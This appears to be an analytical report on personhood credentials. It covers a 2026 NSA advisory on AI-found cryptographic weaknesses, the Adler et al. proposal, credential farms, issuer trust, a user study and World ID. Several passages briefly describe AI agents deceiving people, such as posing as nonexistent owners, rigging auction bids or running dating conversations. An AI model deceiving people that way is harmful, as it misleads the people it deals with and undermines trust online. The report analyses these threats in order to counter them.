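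A separate set of unpublished discoveries could matter more. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US government bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They did not name the cryptography and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of classified systems to check for a list of algorithms. Valsorda (2026) quotes the list in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. It includes most elliptic curves and pairing-based cryptography, which many compact zero-knowledge proofs use.

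Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, infers that common 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified larger curves and another method, RSA. The agency might have published the same list without any new attack. *Feds*, a news report by Matishak and Martin (2026), adds that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken. The list alone is therefore weak evidence for Valsorda's conclusion.

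Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This is not very reassuring, because the people who know the details appear to have promised to keep them secret, according to Soghoian (2026) in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. As of early December 2026, it is not publicly known whether the discoveries affect the cryptography that personhood credentials use.

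If an attacker could solve the discrete logarithm problem, the damage would depend on the credential's design. Suppose Amina's public key is 5⁹ mod 23 = 11. The attacker could take 11 from the issuer's list, work out that her secret key is 9, and then use her credential and compute her tags, 15 and 20. With the forum's and the shop's records, the attacker could also connect her accounts. If the issuer had recorded whose key it was, the attacker could learn her name too.

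Other designs use hash functions to make both the public list and the tags. Breaking elliptic curves would not reveal Amina's secret key in these designs, so her past activity would stay private. But if the zero-knowledge proofs still relied on elliptic curves, an attacker could forge proofs and open any number of accounts.

An issuer can switch to stronger cryptography when credentials are renewed, so the switch is faster if they expire quickly. It would stop new forgeries, but it would not restore Amina's privacy if someone had kept the old list and the services' old records. Issuers that rely on passport chips would have to wait longer, because governments choose how to sign the data and many passports are valid for ten years.

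## Arguments for and against personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose three uses for personhood credentials: reducing the influence of sockpuppets, making bans last, and showing that an AI agent acts for a real person. They also argue that without them, institutions may turn to identity checks that end anonymity online. Most objections concern how people could misuse the credentials and who would control them.

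### The three intended uses

A website that accepts credentials can also allow accounts without them. It could label verified accounts, show their posts to more people, or let users hide unverified ones. Accounts run by AI could still exist, and many are harmless, but an operator with thousands of them could not easily pass them off as thousands of people.

Credentials would also make it harder for someone to return after a ban. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground market in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. With credentials, a website could block the tag that a banned user's device computes for that site, without learning who the user is. The same method could limit people to one free trial or a few concert tickets. But a lasting ban is harsher on someone who broke a rule by accident, so Adler and colleagues want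 services to make their rules easy to find.

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a person with little supervision. An agent may present itself as AI but claim to work for someone who does not exist. In an online auction, a buyer could use ten agents to make very low offers so that the seller underestimates the item's worth. If each agent had to show a tag from its owner's credential, the auction site could see that all ten had the same owner. If an agent caused harm and its owner did nothing, the site could suspend the owner's right to use verified agents.

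Adler and colleagues think using personhood credentials to verify AI agents could work even if verification is voluntary. Honest owners have a reason to verify their agents, so people will start to suspect unverified agents, which gives more owners a reason to verify theirs. The argument assumes that every honest owner can easily get a credential. If many cannot, a missing credential is only weak evidence of dishonesty.

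*AI Identity* (2026) argues that identity systems for AI agents cannot simply extend those for humans, because an agent has no stable feature like a fingerprint and its behaviour can change when someone alters its settings. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) adds that what counts as a single agent depends on its model, its operator and its declared capabilities.

These points matter less for a credential that belongs to the agent's owner. A bigger gap is compensation for people an agent harms. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that victims have to know who the agent's owner is to sue them, and that a personhood credential does not reveal this. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry that people could use to trace an agent's owner. An agent would sign its credential with a private key, and a bank could check the signature against the registry in a fraction of a second. This would help victims,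 but owners would lose their anonymity.

### The warning about identity checks

Adler and colleagues warn that if AI-powered deception overwhelms online services, institutions may respond with systems that link a person's legal identity to a complete record of their online activity. They cite a proposal by two Chinese government bodies for a national system that would connect online activity to legal identities.

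It is less clear whether companies would choose credentials instead. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* argues that social media platforms have a business reason to verify users, because advertisers want to reach real people. But Adler and colleagues mention speculation that platforms tolerate AI accounts because higher user numbers bring in more advertising money.

Credentials might also fail to replace identity checks. Adler and colleagues concede that a dishonest service could trick users into uploading identity documents by claiming it needed them to renew a credential. If credentials are inconvenient, companies may steer people towards easier methods that reveal more about them. Websites that now ask for no proof might also start requiring a credential.

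Laws could limit such demands. India's Supreme Court ruled that banks may not require details from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, to open an account. Adler and colleagues ask whether rules that stop services from demanding government ID should also cover government-issued personhood credentials, but they do not answer the question.

### What a credential does not prove

A credential does not show that its holder wrote a particular post. Someone could hand a verified dating profile to an AI agent and use it to deceive people. Adler and colleagues accept this but argue that a single profile does less harm than many profiles used in parallel. A dating site could forbid members to let AI handle their conversations, but to enforce the rule it would have to look for suspicious behaviour, such as an account that is active at all hours. Adler and colleagues expect AI to weaken this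 kind of behavioural filter.

A personhood credential does not show which person is speaking. A criminal who poses as a company executive on a video call may be a real person with a valid credential.

Sometimes it is enough to know that someone is a real person. Adler and colleagues imagine a man who can no longer speak fluently and makes phone calls with an AI version of his own voice. Companies that block AI voices would reject his calls, but a credential could show that he is a real person without revealing his name.

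### Lending and selling credentials

On 16 August 2024 Manu Sporny, a co-author of the 2024 paper, announced it on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Three days later van Deventer (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, described an attack called a "PHC farm", in which people would keep authenticating themselves on behalf of an AI system, much as workers now solve CAPTCHAs for bots.

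Onofri (2024), replying from the W3C, distinguished issuing a credential from presenting it. Even if every applicant had to visit a police station, the credential could end up in a device farm or under the control of an AI agent. Onofri compared this to a criminal investigation, in which proving that a suspect's computer was involved does not prove who was using it.

The limits that Adler and colleagues propose for each credential would make such farms more expensive without preventing them. The broadband industry's $4.2 million campaign cost roughly 50 cents per fake FCC comment. If the FCC had accepted one comment per credential and renting a credential had cost $20, the same money would have bought 210,000 comments, about one for every 20 genuine ones. At $2 per credential, it would have bought 2.1 million. The protection therefore depends heavily on the rental price, and Idena's pool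 operators had little trouble recruiting people cheaply.

Van Deventer asked whether a limit of two uses an hour and ten a day would help, and how anyone could enforce it. One possible method would extend the tag system. A device could compute each tag from the date and a number from 1 to 10 instead of the service's name, and all services could share a list of the tags already used that day. After ten uses a person would have no new tags left, but nobody could tell which tags came from the same person. Ten uses a day would still allow 3,650 a year, and a limit strict enough to stop a farm would also inconvenience people who log in often.

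### People who cannot get a credential

If issuers relied mainly on identity documents, the roughly 850 million people without any could not enrol. Refugees might struggle to get a credential or keep one. Frequent checks could also discourage people who are less comfortable with technology, including older adults, whom scammers often target.

Adler and colleagues respond that services could reserve credentials for optional features and keep basic access open to everyone. They also hope credentials could widen access, because an estimated 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity for online transactions. This is plausible for people who have paper documents but no digital ones. People with no documents would need an issuer that uses biometrics or a web of trust, and a service willing to accept that issuer's credentials.

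Credentials could help charities and governments detect people who claim aid twice, but Adler and colleagues note that extra administrative steps often stop eligible people from getting help.

### Effects on speech

People who criticise their government need to be anonymous and to believe that they are. Someone with a government-issued credential may fear that officials can track their posts, even if the cryptography prevents it. Adler and colleagues suggest that better public understanding of the technology could ease this fear.

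They also expect that readers may discount unverified posts or dismiss them as disinformation. Their argument about AI agents gives another reason to expect this, because people who learn to distrust agents without credentials may also distrust people without them. A hostile government could exploit this by denying credentials to its opponents. If enrolment required special hardware, the government could keep the hardware out of the country.

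Unlinkable pseudonyms protect dissidents much better than rules that require real names. But they do not help someone who cannot get a credential. That person needs an issuer outside the government's control.

### Does having several issuers solve the problem?

In the 2020 review, Siddarth and her co-authors wanted to avoid depending on states or large companies. The 2024 paper accepts both as issuers and relies on having several issuers to limit the power of each. It does not recommend a root of trust because its co-authors disagree about which is best.

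Having several issuers gives people a choice, but it does not show whether an issuer is honest. Suppose an issuer with one million members secretly adds 10,000 fake keys. Services could not identify them, because the zero-knowledge proofs that protect real members would also hide the fake keys. Adler and colleagues recognise that issuers could create fraudulent credentials and recommend independent audits. An auditor could compare the number of keys with the enrolment records, but people would then have to trust the auditor.

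People may also have less choice of issuer than it seems. If a nonprofit and two companies all rely on passports, someone whose government refuses them a passport cannot enrol with any of the three. A real alternative needs a different root of trust. Services also decide which issuers to accept, so a credential from a small issuer may be of little use. Having several issuers therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, the dependence treated as a problem in the 2020 review.

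Daniel Hardman raised a more basic objection in a W3C list message that van Deventer quoted. Hardman argued that the 2024 paper confuses personhood with identity. A criminal with fake passports from 100 countries is still a person, but to limit that criminal to one account, a service has to recognise the same individual each time. Hardman considers this a form of identity even if nobody learns a name, and therefore preferred the term "human identity credential". This is a reasonable criticism of the name, but services would still need to limit each person to one account to stop Sybil attacks.

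Hardman also objected to institutions deciding who is human. Hardman proposed instead that people automatically give one another credentials when they meet, for example on a plane or in an orchestra. Software would then look for chains of trusted people between strangers. These credentials could help show that someone is human, but they would not limit anyone to one vote, because each person could collect thousands of them.

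The W3C (2024) index of that month's messages lists no reply from Sporny, but the two returned to the subject a year later. In a July 2025 exchange that Herman (2025) reproduces, Sporny argued that credentials work only if they come from issuers people already trust. In August Sporny (2025) agreed that governments should not be the only source of proof of personhood, but expected them to remain a primary one for some time. Sporny saw promise in birth certificates and notaries, but wrote that the people developing standards still lacked "a truly compelling solution" for creating a broad base of issuers. Sporny was not speaking for the other co-authors, but the concession is important because their proposal depends on such a base.

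Hardman (2025) replied that a government could run the process as long as a named official signed each credential, as a judge signs an adoption decree. This would make an individual accountable, but a hostile government could still choose the officials. Signing could also weaken privacy if services could see who had signed a credential, because the holder would be hidden only among the people that official had enrolled.

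### What potential users prefer

Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people in October 2024 for a study also titled *Personhood Credentials*. Ten lived in the United States, 12 in the UK or the EU, and one in New Zealand. The participants watched a video about the credentials, discussed six settings, including banking, healthcare and social media, and sketched systems they would like to use. Sharma (2025) presented the work in *Verifying Humanness*, a talk at a USENIX conference the following June. Ide and Sharma's slides give the number of participants in the interviews and design sessions as 27.

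Participants trusted governments most as issuers, followed by nonprofits. Some accepted private companies for social media and AI applications. One participant rejected government credentials for social media, where many people expect to be anonymous, as "another layer of surveillance".

Some participants thought credentials would make online services fairer. One, who earned money from online surveys, suspected that bots were taking places in them. Another wanted to keep bots out of games. But one participant preferred email checks to an iris scan because it was clearer what information the company would keep.

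Several participants suggested regular face or fingerprint checks to stop people from sharing credentials. Another participant wanted a credential that expired after a set time and stored no sensitive details. These proposals are hard to combine because repeated biometric checks need stored data to compare each new scan with.

The study identifies concerns, but it cannot show how common they are. According to Ide and Sharma, 87% of participants had a bachelor's degree and 65% had a background in technology, so they were unlikely to resemble people without identity documents. The banking example also combined the credential with a passport or driving licence and a face scan. Some answers may therefore reflect opinions about ordinary identity checks.

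### World ID

World ID, which began as part of the Worldcoin project, gives people a credential after a device called the Orb scans their irises. It was the largest proof-of-personhood system that Adler and colleagues found, with 6 million sign-ups announced by July 2024. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022. At that time, one issuer was far ahead of its rivals, whereas Adler and colleagues want a balance among several issuers.

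World has since moved into business services. In July 2026 the World Foundation raised $52.5 million to bring World ID to organisations, consumers and AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). In October World introduced a package for banks that combines the World ID app, a tool for Zoom calls and AgentKit, which covers dealings with AI agents, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026). Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, adds that the tools include liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera.

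The Zoom tool goes further than a personhood credential because it also checks identity. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that a blue badge shows that a participant is human and is the person they claim to be. A bank worried about fake executives needs both assurances. The financial firms will also keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees, who may find it hard to refuse their employer.

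Nusca reports that World does not create a central database of individuals and encrypts their data so that the company cannot read it. World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, says that everything is open source and auditable. Adler and colleagues report that several jurisdictions investigated Worldcoin and that some restricted its data collection, claiming that it broke local law. Some restrictions had ended by August 2024.

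World also has ties to the 2024 paper. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity, which led World ID's early development. Two of the paper's three corresponding authors, Steven Adler and Zoë Hitzig, listed OpenAI as an affiliation. The acknowledgments thank Sandro Herbig of Tools for Humanity for contributing to the paper's ideas. In October 2026, FinWave Japan identified Herbig as president of Tools for Humanity.

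Adler and colleagues disclose Altman's two roles and say that they do not endorse World ID or any other system. Parts of their argument count against World's approach. They oppose a single issuer, say that credentials do not need biometrics, and warn that cryptocurrency tokens can complicate an issuer's relationship with its users. World would still benefit if governments followed their advice to encourage the use of personhood credentials.

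### Government credentials

Existing government systems differ in how much they reveal. Estonia's national ID card lets people sign contracts online, but it is designed to identify the signer. Adler and colleagues consider British Columbia's Person Credential similar to their proposal but do not say it meets both of their requirements. The EU plans digital identity wallets that store data on the user's device, and Ide and Sharma described them in June 2025 as still in testing. None of these authors identifies a government pilot that meets both requirements.

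Ide and Sharma write that services have little reason to accept credentials that few people hold, and issuers have little reason to offer credentials that few services accept. Adler and colleagues suggest that governments could create some of the initial demand by using the credentials in public consultations.
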